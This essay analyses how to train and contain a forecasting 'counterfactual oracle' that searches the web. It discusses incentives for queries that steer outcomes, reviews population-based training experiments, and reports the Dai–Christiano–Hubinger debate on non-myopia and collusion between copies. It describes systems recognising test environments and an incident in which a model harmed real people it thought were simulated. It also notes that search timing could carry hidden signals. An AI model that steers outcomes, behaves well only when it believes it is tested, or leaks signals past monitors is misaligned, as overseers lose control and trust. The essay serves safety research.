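Actual training runs can be far smaller than this. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to search for evidence and forecast events. The run had 33 training steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 attempts per question, or 16,896 attempts in total. If half the attempts had used one query and half another, and their scores had been independent, the smallest detectable improvement in score would have been about 0.006. If only 1 attempt in 100 had received a reward, it would have been about 0.06.

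These figures assume that the system learns about each query separately. But a single habit, such as always clicking on the advertisements of the company in question, might change many targets. The system could learn such a habit much faster than a trick that worked only once, because it would learn from every episode in which it did this.

### Why a capable system might not need trials

The calculation also assumes that the system can learn a query's effect only by trying the query. Someone who has to predict how many calls a helpline will get today knows, without trying it, that calling the helpline adds one. A language model may know many such effects before its first episode. Training then only needs to teach it a general habit of choosing queries for their expected effect on the score. It could acquire this habit from informative queries, whose benefits are much easier to detect, and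 later apply it to a steering query it had never tried.

Hudson describes two ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without such trials. It might evaluate several predictions internally and output the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn from historical data, which it cannot affect, and then be used in a setting where it has information that it can influence the outcome. Both could apply to queries as well as predictions.

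Historical data can't settle how such a system will behave. Rubi and Johannes point out that a system that reports its honest estimates does as well on this data as one that tries to maximise its score. They see some reason to expect the honest one, because it is simpler. Both have to estimate probabilities, but only the second has to work out which report would score best.

This reason is weaker for queries. A system that looks for useful information must already predict what a query will return and how much the result will improve its forecast. Also considering the query's effect on the target is a smaller extra step. Training might still produce a system that values searches only for what they reveal, but high scores on historical questions wouldn't show that training had done so.

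Bengio and colleagues distinguish foreseeing the effects of one's outputs from choosing outputs for those effects. They argue that their predictor is unlikely to do the second, because a harmful predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and training that doesn't depend on consequences would not favor that rare combination. A counterfactual oracle trained with live searches lacks this protection because its training selects for the consequences of its queries, even if only weakly.

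The system's foresight is also limited. To prefer a steering query worth 0.001, it would have to estimate that small benefit accurately and compare it with what other searches might reveal. For most single page requests, that would take a very detailed model of the world.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built simple tests of whether different training methods lead a system to change its own future data, an effect they call auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

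In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but it removes the first number's variance in the next round, so the learner can then predict that number perfectly. A learner that is supposed to consider only the current round fails the test if it does this.

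The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect.

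Learners trained with ordinary methods almost always passed. The first test used stochastic gradient descent, and the second used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed both tests, although the scoring formula had not changed. Replacement favours learners that have made a later round easier for themselves, even when each learner's own training ignores later rounds.

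A method without this extra step could fail as well. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up mostly cooperating. Because it tends to repeat its moves, it usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection. Without special starting conditions, however, Q-learning always learned to defect.

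The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more once accuracy passed about 60 per cent. At low accuracy it changed them less. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it exploits an incentive to change users' interests, although the simulation was very crude.

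One remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the next round easier left the benefit to another. In the simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, but it did not noticeably help in the news simulation.

The good results for ordinary training methods are less reassuring for an oracle that searches. In both simple tests, cheating brought a benefit only in a later round, which those methods did not take into account. A query that steers the outcome raises the score in its own episode, and training uses that score to reinforce the query, although noise may still hide the benefit. Developers who train several versions of an oracle and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts would add a selection step much like population-based training.

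No direct successor to these experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), deliberately rewards a system across episodes. It trains a language model on several consecutive attempts at a task and credits each attempt with the rewards of later ones, reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two attempts later counts for 81 per cent of its value. The purpose is to make the model explore early and use what it learns later, which is reasonable for many tasks. Training a counterfactual oracle this way would remove the condition that its reward ends with the episode.

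### Does training produce systems that care about later episodes?

An oracle that cares only about the current episode could still send a steering query, but one that also cares about later episodes would have more reasons to influence the world. It might leave helpful traces on the web for its successors, or try to make future questions easier. In the comments on Dai's post on counterfactual oracles, Dai, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Ofer debated whether training could produce such an oracle.

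Ofer described a training method that uses only the result of the current episode. It replaces all the system's internal settings with random ones if the system fails, and leaves them alone if it succeeds. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time lasts 10 episodes on average, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time lasts 100. If the second does better because it makes later episodes easier, the method favours it, even though no single episode rewards that behaviour.

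Dai replied that gradient descent changes the settings in whatever direction reduces the current episode's error, so it should move away from settings that sacrifice the current episode for later ones. Ofer agreed that the argument did not apply to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary methods.

Hubinger called optimizing for later episodes "non-myopia" and distinguished two sources. Population-based training can reward it directly, which is a fault in the training objective. Ordinary training might also produce it by accident, if systems that optimize for later episodes are simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted this, arguing that a system would probably have some internal setting for how far ahead it optimizes, and that gradient descent would keep reducing that setting until the system optimized only for the current episode.

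Hubinger disagreed, at least for reinforcement learning. He argued that a system that learns to plan across the steps of an episode may naturally keep planning past its end, especially in the real world, where its actions in one episode can affect the next. Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained by supervised learning need not have several steps, so it would not learn to plan across them in the first place. For reinforcement learning, Dai suggested making the system ignore later steps within an episode too.

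Web search weakens both of Dai's answers. A searching oracle has to take several steps and plan ahead, because an early search is useful only if it improves the final answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some evidence on how the reward affects such planning. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to a policy called "Bayes DP", while rewarding single steps produced behaviour closest to one called "KG". If these names have their usual meanings, the first policy plans over the whole episode and the second looks only one step ahead.

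Christiano said that most training methods in use were known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. Dai asked how to recognise such a method, and Christiano suggested checking whether the method would be more likely to produce a system that helps future episodes. Ofer's method clearly would, while normal reinforcement learning has no obvious mechanism for doing so. However, Christiano knew of no mechanical test. Rubi and Johannes later reached a similar view, that training could plausibly lead a system to care only about the current episode, but that nobody can yet guarantee or check this.

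Christiano's point helps less than it seems to with an oracle that searches. Even if training converges perfectly on reward within each episode, that reward includes the benefit of using searches to steer the outcome.

### Search systems trained on the live web

Most of the recent experiments couldn't have rewarded steering. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tells its system that it can call a search engine, but the tool searches a fixed collection of documents. Afifi and colleagues used live searches, but their questions, taken from the prediction market Polymarket, were about events that had already happened. Training brought their system's stated probabilities closer to how often events occurred and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. This shows that even a fairly short training run on the final score can change how a system searches. But a search couldn't change a past event,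 so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a system would learn to steer.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further by training systems on events that had not happened yet. Each evening, their software selects about 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day, drawn from 72 websites. A system must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. About a day later, the software collects the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the system. Three open-source systems improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds.

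In this setup a search could in principle affect both the outcome and the reward, but one of the example questions asks for the highest temperature in Dallas, which no web search is likely to change. Noise is another obstacle. If each question gave one independent comparison, 320,000 questions for each of two queries would take 1,280 days at 500 questions a day, or about 350 years with erasure in 1 episode out of 100.

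FutureWorld also allows several attempts at the same question, which all share one real outcome. This could keep a method such as GRPO from rewarding some steering. Suppose eight attempts all forecast an event at 90 per cent, and a search in one of them makes the event certain. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, the expected score rises from 0.91 to 0.99 for all eight, so the steering attempt gains no advantage. If it also raises its own forecast to 100 per cent, it scores 1, which is only 0.01 more than the others. But GRPO divides this lead by the spread of scores, so the lead could still have a large effect on training if the other forecasts were identical.

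None of this replaces a direct test, and no one seems to have run one on systems trained on live searches. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report describes unsanctioned actions by AI systems on the live internet, but it does not show that any system acted to make its own forecast more accurate.

Researchers could run a first test on a simulated web, without risking effects on real companies. They could train one system where a particular query changes the target, and another where the same query returns the same page but changes nothing. If the first system sent that query more often, the change in the target would be the likely reason. Each attempt would need its own copy of the simulated world, so that only the attempt that steered the target benefited. Varying the size of the effect would show how much noise it takes to hide the incentive. To test for foresight, researchers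 could describe a new steering effect to a trained system and see whether it used the query before it had ever been rewarded for doing so.

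## Can searches be withheld from the world in the rewarded episodes, as answers are?

Designers can keep the oracle's searches from the outside world in rewarded episodes, but only if the results come from something other than the live web. The oracle could search a stored copy of the web in those episodes and the live web in the rest. It would then gain nothing by steering outcomes with its searches. But the results may reveal which web it is searching, which would let it detect when nothing it does will earn a reward. In a more promising design, the oracle writes a list of searches as its answer and someone else runs them.

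### A stored web for the rewarded episodes

In the design closest to the original idea, a machine decides at random, at the start of each episode, whether the episode will be rewarded. In rewarded episodes, which occur with probability ε, the oracle's queries go to a stored copy of the web inside the sealed system, and the machine later erases the answer. In the other episodes, the queries go to the live web, people read the answer, and the reward is zero. Nobody seems to have proposed this two-source design for a counterfactual oracle, so the analysis here is derived from the original argument.

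In a rewarded episode, no outside server receives the query q, so the target has the same probability distribution whichever query the oracle sends:

P(F | E, q) = P(F | E) for every q

Live searches broke this condition. In the earlier profit example, query B held the profit steady and scored −1, while an informative query scored −4. On the stored web, B doesn't affect the profit and scores −9, so the oracle prefers the informative query, provided the copy contains the relevant news. On the live web, B would still steady the profit but would receive no reward. The same is true of a query that would get the oracle released.

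This guarantee covers only the score of the episode in which the oracle sends the query. If episodes overlap, a live query from an unrewarded episode can still change a target that will later be used to score a rewarded one. The oracle that sent the query gains nothing from this if it cares only about its own episode. The design also doesn't prevent accidents, because following a link that deletes something does no damage on a stored web, so training there doesn't teach the oracle to avoid such links on the live web.

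Developers already train many search systems on one source and use them on another, mainly to save money. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, contrasts training on closed local databases with training on the live web, and describes ZeroSearch, which replaces the search engine with a language model that makes up the documents. *SearchGym* (2026) reports that systems trained in an offline simulation also perform well on the live web. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a system trained on a local copy of Wikipedia kept over 96 per cent of the accuracy of one trained with live Google searches, and trained about 13 times faster. These results suggest that systems trained on a copy lose little accuracy on benchmark questions, which have fixed answers. They may lose more on forecasts, because forecasts depend on recent news.

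### Why an answer can disappear and a query can't

The oracle produces its answer at the end of an episode and needs no reply to it, so a machine can erase the answer without affecting the work behind it. The oracle sends a search query in the middle of that work, and the query is useful only if the oracle gets a reply that depends on it, so something has to process the query. If a machine deleted every query in the rewarded episodes, the oracle would learn to forecast without searching.

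Because a search needs a reply, the random draw also has to come earlier. A sealed oracle can finish its answer before anyone draws the number. In the two-source design, the draw determines where the first query goes, so it has to happen before the oracle does anything.

Drawing early is not always a problem. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes an autonomous system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The system consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which happens perhaps once in 100,000 flips. In either case, it acts on a prediction of what the person would say after heads. Christiano assumes that the predictor can't predict how the coin will land, which is reasonable if the designers hide the result until the predictor has finished. The result is harder to hide in the two-source design, because every reply comes from the source that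 the draw selected.

### What the replies give away

An oracle that recognises the stored web has a strong incentive to be careful, because its reward is at stake. If it recognises the live web, its training no longer constrains its searches. Similarly, training would not constrain a sealed oracle's answers if the oracle could tell that people would read them.

Suppose that each lookup has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the stored web through a missing or outdated page, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 lookups reveals it is

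1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

| Lookups per episode | Chance of at least one clue on the stored web | Rewarded episodes without a clue, per 100,000 episodes (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 817 |
| 50 | 64% | 364 |
| 100 | 87% | 133 |
| 200 | 98% | 18 |

An ideal reward-maximiser would still behave well after 50 lookups without a clue. The chance that it is in a rewarded episode has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 270, but this doesn't change which action is best, just as a smaller ε wouldn't.

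A trained system is less reliable. It can learn how to behave when it has seen no clue only from rewarded episodes without one, and with 200 lookups there are 18 of those in 100,000 episodes. It could learn careful habits for episodes with visible gaps and hardly any for the rest. Turner's worry about the sealed design was a system with aims of its own. Such a system could use its early lookups to test the source and behave well until it was fairly sure it was on the live web.

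A 2 per cent rate may be optimistic. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use to train search systems. The copy lacked some of the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, or 37 per cent. If each question needed two pages, and pages were missing independently at the same rate, that rate would be about 21 per cent. However, a system won't notice every missing page, since it may not know that the page existed.

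Gaps in the copy also distort what a system learns. Zhao and colleagues found 866 questions with missing evidence that one system answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Training therefore reinforced the correct attempts, although they probably relied more on memory than on searching. Across four training methods, using the incomplete copy lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. The simulated environments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) can deliberately return partial results to make a system take extra steps. An oracle trained on an incomplete copy might similarly learn to send more queries, and keep doing so on the live web.

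Recent pages are a more serious problem than missing ones, because they can show the oracle that it will get no reward. Suppose the designers copied the web last night, and this morning the company reported a fire at its main factory. An oracle that finds the report and has the date of the copy can tell for certain that it is searching the live web. The designers could filter such reports out of the live results, but that would remove most of the benefit of searching live. They could also have a language model add invented news to the stored copy, so that fresh reports appeared there too. But invented fires don't affect real profits, so the oracle would learn in rewarded episodes to ignore reports of fires.

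Some fresh information could avoid this problem. If the designers remove the date, a live share price looks much like yesterday's, and the oracle would forecast slightly better by treating it as yesterday's price. Major news is harder to disguise, and it is the main reason to search the live web.

### How well current systems recognise a substitute

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a system might suspect a test: its task, and the realism of its environment, including the replies from its tools. The two-source design has the considerable advantage of removing the first, because users' real questions appear in both kinds of episode. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to identify tests from records of its own work. It recognised 98.9 to 100 per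 cent of ordinary tests, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions, and mistook about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests.

Williams and colleagues also measured how convincing simulated tool replies can be, using coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to choose the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the record of the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past replies and read-only access to live services.

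This suggests that a good substitute is possible, but if the stored web consulted live services to make its replies more realistic, the oracle's queries would reach the outside world again. The judge was also the same kind of model as the simulator, and a more capable oracle might notice more than the judge did.

Some recent systems already flag tool results as fabricated. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran eight models through simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 89 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent of runs, and the other models in less than 10 per cent.

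Timing can also be a clue that the web is stored. *Trilemma* (2026) describes an AI agent that treated its environment as simulated mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call. A stored web would need convincing clocks and delays as well as convincing pages.

Mistaking the live web for a copy is also dangerous. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had access to the live internet and took harmful actions against real people, whom it described as simulated. In later simulations of the incident, it often continued even though, when asked separately, it said that this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it complete the task. The two-source design depends on keeping the oracle unsure whether its searches are real, so the oracle might make the same mistake and take risks on the live web that it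 would otherwise avoid.

### Delaying the live web, or doing without it

The designers could delay access to the live web until after the draw. The oracle would search a stored copy of the web and commit to an answer before a machine drew the random number. In a rewarded episode, the machine would erase the answer and the scorer would wait for the outcome. Otherwise, the oracle would search the live web and revise its answer.

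This restores the original timing, and nothing before the draw can reveal its result. But access to the live web then reveals to the oracle that it won't be rewarded. Users would receive two forecasts, and training would have shaped only the older one. They could ask the oracle to cite recent news that explains any large difference, but this would not catch a harmful search before the oracle sent it.

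The designers could also use the stored web in every episode. The oracle would then have no live web to distinguish from the copy, its queries would never leave the system, and the designers could make the draw after it answered. The forecasts' accuracy would depend on how complete the copy was and, for some questions, how recent. A day-old copy might hardly affect a forecast of profits in three months, but a forecast of tomorrow's share price could miss the most important news.

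### A list of searches as the answer

The problem of replies disappears if the oracle doesn't run its own searches. Users instead ask the oracle what to search for, and it answers with a list of queries. A machine then randomly erases or keeps the list. If the machine keeps the list, the oracle gets no reward, and people or a separate program run the searches on the live web. Another oracle reads the results and makes the forecast.

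The list is an ordinary answer, so the draw can come after it, and the oracle never sees a reply that might reveal the source. Developers already divide the work in a similar way. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) uses a GPT model to write candidate queries and collects the matching pages before training a different model to search them.

It is less obvious how to score a list of searches that nobody runs on the live web. The scorer could run the erased list privately on a stored copy of the web, give the results to a fixed forecasting program, and reward the oracle for the accuracy of the program's forecast. Since the oracle isn't waiting for a reply, the scorer can wait until an independent crawler has copied that day's web. A search for news of a factory fire that morning could then earn credit, which was impossible when the oracle needed its reply at once.

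The designers could instead compare the erased list with one that human experts write for the same question. The oracle would then learn to predict what experts would search for. This fits the outcome of Armstrong's contest for good questions to ask an oracle. In *results of usd1 000 oracle contest*, he wrote that the best suggestions for the counterfactual design used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. But the oracle would have no incentive to suggest a useful search that the experts would have missed.

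Random trials could get around this limit. *Contest* (Armstrong 2019), which offered $1,000 for such questions, gives the example of choosing which team to fund. The oracle has to say which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. If nobody sees its answer, the funders pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare their results. Similarly, the designers could run randomly chosen lists of searches after an erasure and measure how well each list helped a forecaster.

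However, running those trials on the live web would reward steering. A list containing query B would produce the most accurate forecasts, so the oracle would honestly recommend it and people would run it. The random choice keeps the oracle from influencing the trial but doesn't distinguish lists that inform from lists that steer, whereas running the trials on a stored web would.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a related test for their low-bandwidth oracle, which is to fund the research project it recommends alongside a random one and reward the oracle for the difference in results. For searches, this would be worse than a random trial, because the oracle's own list of searches would go out to the live web before its reward was decided.

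Separating the jobs also lets the forecasting oracle receive live search results even in its rewarded episodes, because it doesn't choose the searches. It can therefore learn how to use fresh news. The searches may still affect the target, but the forecaster can't change them.

The main drawback is that the oracle can't use one result to choose its next search. The designers could partly fix this by working in rounds, giving the results of each list to an oracle that writes the next list. Each round would need its own draw, and an erasure would end the search. With five rounds and ε = 0.01, about 5 per cent of questions would lose part of their search.

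### Would one oracle write its list to help another?

The list-writing oracle gets no reward when people run its searches, but the forecasting oracle may be in a rewarded episode then. The two oracles might be copies of the same system, and the first could make the second's forecast more accurate by putting query B on its list.

A similar problem came up in a discussion under Armstrong's contest post. Hubinger proposed that, after an erasure, a person should answer the original question with the oracle's help on subquestions. A program would then compare that answer with the oracle's hidden one. Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the subquestions to make the main answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that each oracle would be maximising its payoff on its own question, so the other questions wouldn't matter. He added that if an oracle were maximising its performance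 more broadly, the design would have a problem anyway, since the oracle could use one answer to get an easier question next.

In Christiano's view, the list-writer has no reason to include B. If the machine erases the list, B runs only on a stored web and gives the scorer no useful information. If people run the list, the list-writer gets zero reward. This argument requires the list-writer to be indifferent to the forecaster's reward. Hubinger pointed out that tests would hardly distinguish an oracle that valued only its own reward from one that valued its copies' rewards equally.

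Dai thought that questions nested inside other questions carried a special risk. If an oracle cared about doing well on a fixed range of questions, manipulating later ones would only change which questions came up, but manipulating a subquestion could improve its score on the main question. Christiano doubted that the distinction was so clear, because an answer to one question can also affect the answer to the next. Dai's concern applies to a search list because it can change the target the forecaster is trying to predict.

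Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only if a machine also erased its answers to all the subquestions. Dai objected that people would then have to do all the work themselves. The same remedy fails for searches. If the forecaster were rewarded only when the list of searches was also erased, it would never be rewarded for a forecast that used search results. And if the two erasures were drawn separately at ε = 0.01, both would happen only once in 10,000 questions.

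Hubinger also considered subtracting the other oracles' losses from each oracle's loss, so that they could not all gain by cooperating. But he noted that the subtracted amount would not depend on the oracle's answer to its own question, so gradient descent would make the same adjustments as without the subtraction.

Christiano thought the debate relied too much on incentives. He wanted an argument that training would find a system with the right property, since a system might not pursue reward as such reasoning assumes. By default, he imagined developers collecting data and then choosing the model that best predicted the outcomes in the erased episodes. The data would already exist when they compared the models, so a model would get no credit for influence it might have had on the world. Armstrong awarded him $50 for the critique, saying it had improved his understanding of both their approaches.

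If developers test several systems on the live web, each combining a list-writer and a forecaster, and keep the one that forecasts best, they could select a system whose search lists make companies' profits steadier, even though no list was ever rewarded for steering. They could avoid this by choosing the list-writer for its results on stored copies of the web and comparing forecasters on identical search results.

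## Can the oracle search without anyone outside seeing what it asks?

An oracle can search privately by using a copy of the web that its operators keep inside the sealed system. Its software could also encrypt each query so that a search provider can answer without reading it, although the provider would still see when and how often the oracle searches. Both methods exist, but their developers built them for other purposes, and neither finds fresh news as well as live search does.

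As before, each method preserves the safety argument only if the target doesn't depend on the query in erased episodes. The query therefore has to stay secret until the scorer has recorded the outcome, which takes three months for a forecast of profits in three months. People may read the query after that, because it can no longer change the recorded outcome. The operators would also use the same method in every episode. If they used a stored web only in rewarded episodes, the replies could reveal to the oracle whether it would be rewarded.

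### Searching a stored copy of the web

ChatGPT already has a setting, Lockdown Mode, that limits its browsing to saved copies of web pages, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. An oracle under this restriction could search for a company's name and "unpaid suppliers" without contacting an outside search engine or the company's website.

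The setting also blocks some routes other than browsing by which data could leave. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, it stops ChatGPT from downloading files, fetching images from the web or running its long automated research tasks. But it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In workspaces that an organisation manages, connected apps may also keep working, and users of personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat. An oracle's designers would have to close all these gaps, because a steering query could leave through any of them.

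OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar option for organisations with strict rules about data. ChatGPT searches only OpenAI's own index and saved pages, so it can't read a page that isn't there. Pages may be missing because a site blocks crawlers, requires a login or relies heavily on scripts, or because the page is new or rarely visited. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a particular page by a given time, and recommends live search for the latest information. The results may not show when a page was saved, so a forecaster that reads about falling profits may not know whether they fell last week or last year.

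Developers who build on OpenAI's models can restrict the search tool to saved pages with a single setting. OpenAI notes that live access is the default and that the older preview version of the tool ignores the setting. Operators who chose the preview version could therefore think their oracle's searches were private while it was searching the live web. The tool can also draw on real-time feeds of sports, weather and financial data, so operators would need to check whether the setting covers those feeds too.

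These options keep queries away from other companies, but OpenAI's servers still process them. Lockdown Mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models, or which records a workspace's administrators can inspect. If an employee reads the oracle's query about unpaid suppliers and warns the company's bank, the target depends on the query, even though no other company received it. To prevent this, the oracle's operators could run the stored web themselves and lock its logs until the scorer has recorded the outcome.

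### How well systems search a fixed collection

A stored web can be useful without being huge. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents so that researchers could compare search systems fairly. It comes with 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set designed to be hard to answer by browsing the web. The documents average about 32,000 characters, so the whole collection contains about 3.2 billion characters and would fit on a phone.

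OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 26.2 per cent of the questions correctly without searching and 59.9 per cent when it searched the live web through Google. With a traditional keyword search of the small stored collection, it answered 55.9 per cent correctly. With a newer tool that searches the same collection by meaning, it answered 70.1 per cent, about ten percentage points more than with Google.

This comparison favours the stored collection, because the researchers made sure it contained the answers. They gave an OpenAI model each question with its correct answer and asked it to find web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for more where it was insufficient. To make the search harder, the researchers added misleading documents, which they found by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches. Nobody could build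 a collection this way for an open forecast, because the answer isn't known yet.

The experiment does show how much depends on the search tool. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered 35.4 per cent of the questions with the better tool. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5 per cent. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding documents that were in the collection. An oracle's designers could work on that problem without sending any queries outside.

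### A missing page can become a delayed query

A stored copy of the web can leak the oracle's queries when it is updated. Suppose the oracle requests a page on the company's website that the copy lacks. The system logs the missing page, and a crawler fetches it that night. The company's server then receives a request that the oracle caused, only a few hours late. The delay hardly matters if the forecast covers the next three months. The oracle can therefore affect outside servers by choosing which missing pages to request, almost as it could by visiting those pages itself.

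OpenAI's offline search might have this loophole. OpenAI says a page's popularity can affect how often it refreshes the page, but does not explain how it measures popularity. If requests from ChatGPT count, an oracle that requests the same page in thousands of episodes could make the crawler visit that page more often.

People can also carry out a query later. When a page is missing, OpenAI suggests that users upload it, paste its text or switch to live search where their workspace allows it. If an oracle asked for a page this way during an erased episode, a person would read the request and might visit the site, and erasing the final answer would not undo either.

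To close the loophole, the operators would have to set the crawler's schedule without looking at the oracle's requests. They could still keep a list of missing pages and fetch each one after the episode in which the oracle requested it. An oracle that cares only about its own episode would then gain nothing from the crawler's visit. But a page that the oracle needed for a three-month forecast might arrive three months later.

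### Replacing the search engine with a language model

The oracle's queries would also stay private if a language model on the designers' own computers wrote the search results. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained systems to search this way because live searches were expensive and varied in quality. When the system in training writes a query, another language model, instructed to act as Google, writes five documents of about 30 words each. A single word in its instructions determines whether the documents are useful or unhelpful ("noisy").

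The share of noisy results rises during training, so that the system learns the basics before it has to cope with bad results. If t is the fraction of training completed, the chance of a noisy result is

p(t) = p_start + (p_end − p_start) · (4^t − 1) / 3

For the smallest Qwen model, the chance rose from 0 to 25 per cent during training. It was still only about 8 per cent at the halfway point, because 4^t is 2 there.

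This system averaged 34.5 per cent on seven sets of factual questions after training with the imitation search engine, compared with 32.8 per cent after training with Google. The average was 32.6 per cent when the researchers fixed the chance of a noisy result at 50 per cent throughout training, so the small advantage over Google seems to come from controlling the difficulty rather than from better documents. About 64,000 searches with the imitation engine cost $70.80 in computing, compared with $586.70 for Google results.

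This method passes the test while the imitation engine is in use, because no query leaves the designers' computers. However, Sun and colleagues used the imitation engine only for training. When they evaluated the systems, all of them searched with Google, so outsiders could have seen their queries.

An imitation engine is also useless for finding out what is happening in the world. In ZeroSearch, its instructions include the question and the correct answer. When asked who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, it produced a "useful" document that correctly named Tom Dumoulin, but it made up the rest and put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third place.

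For an open forecast, nobody has an answer to put in the instructions. The invented documents then depend only on the query, on what the imitation engine learned in its own training and on chance. If the oracle already knows everything the engine learned, a reply r tells it nothing about the target:

P(F | E, q, r) = P(F | E)

In the earlier profit example, the variance would stay at 9 and the expected squared-error score at −9, however many searches the oracle ran. The engine could help only if it had information the oracle lacked, perhaps because its training data were more recent. It would then act as an unreliable stored web, because the oracle could not easily tell which results came from the training data and which were fabricated.

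### How a server can answer a question it cannot read

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the operator learning which entry it was. A simple version uses two servers with identical copies of the database. Suppose the four entries in the database are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the oracle's software has to fetch the third.

The software picks a random set of entries, for example the first and the fourth, and asks server A whether their sum is odd or even. The sum is 2, so server A replies "even". The software then adds the third entry to the set and asks server B the same question. The sum is now 3, so server B replies "odd". The two sets differ only in the third entry, so the different replies mean that entry is 1. If the replies had matched, it would have been 0. When the random set already contains the third entry, the software removes it before asking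 server B.

Four entries can form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. Whichever entry the software wants, each server is equally likely to receive any of the 16, so one set alone gives no information about the query. The software can retrieve a whole web page, which is a long string of ones and zeros, with the same two sets by asking for one odd-or-even reply for each position in the string. If the servers' operators compare their sets, they can identify the entry the software wanted, because it is the only one that appears in one set but not the other.

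A real web search has to find relevant pages as well as fetch known entries. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, by Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, describes a search engine that does this without relying on two operators to keep their records apart. The user's software turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, encrypts the list and sends it to Tiptoe's servers. The servers hold a similar list for every page. The encryption lets them add and multiply the hidden numbers, so they can calculate how well each page matches the query without decrypting it. They return encrypted scores that only the user's software can read.

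The servers have to process every page for every query, because skipping a page would reveal that it was irrelevant. Private search therefore takes a lot of computation, although much less than it did in earlier systems. Tiptoe searched 360 million pages on a cluster of 45 servers. Each query took as much work as one processor core does in 145 seconds, and the user waited 2.7 seconds for results. Each query also required 56.9 MiB of data traffic, about three quarters of it before the user entered the query. Henzinger and colleagues put the cost at $0.003 per query.

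Stanford's *PIR 3*, a set of course slides, acknowledges that Tiptoe's search quality "cannot compete with non-private search". On a standard test, Tiptoe's average position for the best page was 7.7, compared with 2.3 for a leading non-private method. To reduce network traffic, Tiptoe sorts pages into groups by topic and returns scores for only one group, without revealing which. It picked the group containing the best page for only about 35 per cent of the test queries. For the rest, the best page did not appear among the 100 results. Tiptoe also handles names, addresses and phone numbers badly, which would matter to an oracle looking for news about a small company.

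### What encrypted searches still give away

Henzinger and colleagues define privacy in almost the same terms as the test. Under their definition, no efficient method can tell which of any two queries produced the messages that Tiptoe's servers receive. If only those messages leave the sealed system, their effects outside it should be practically independent of the query's wording.

However, Tiptoe doesn't hide when a user searches or how often. An oracle that may send between 0 and 50 searches can choose among 51 totals, so it can send more than 5 bits. If it can also decide in each minute of an hour whether to search, it can send 60 bits. The designers could prevent this by having the software send exactly one encrypted search every minute, using a meaningless one when the oracle has nothing to ask.

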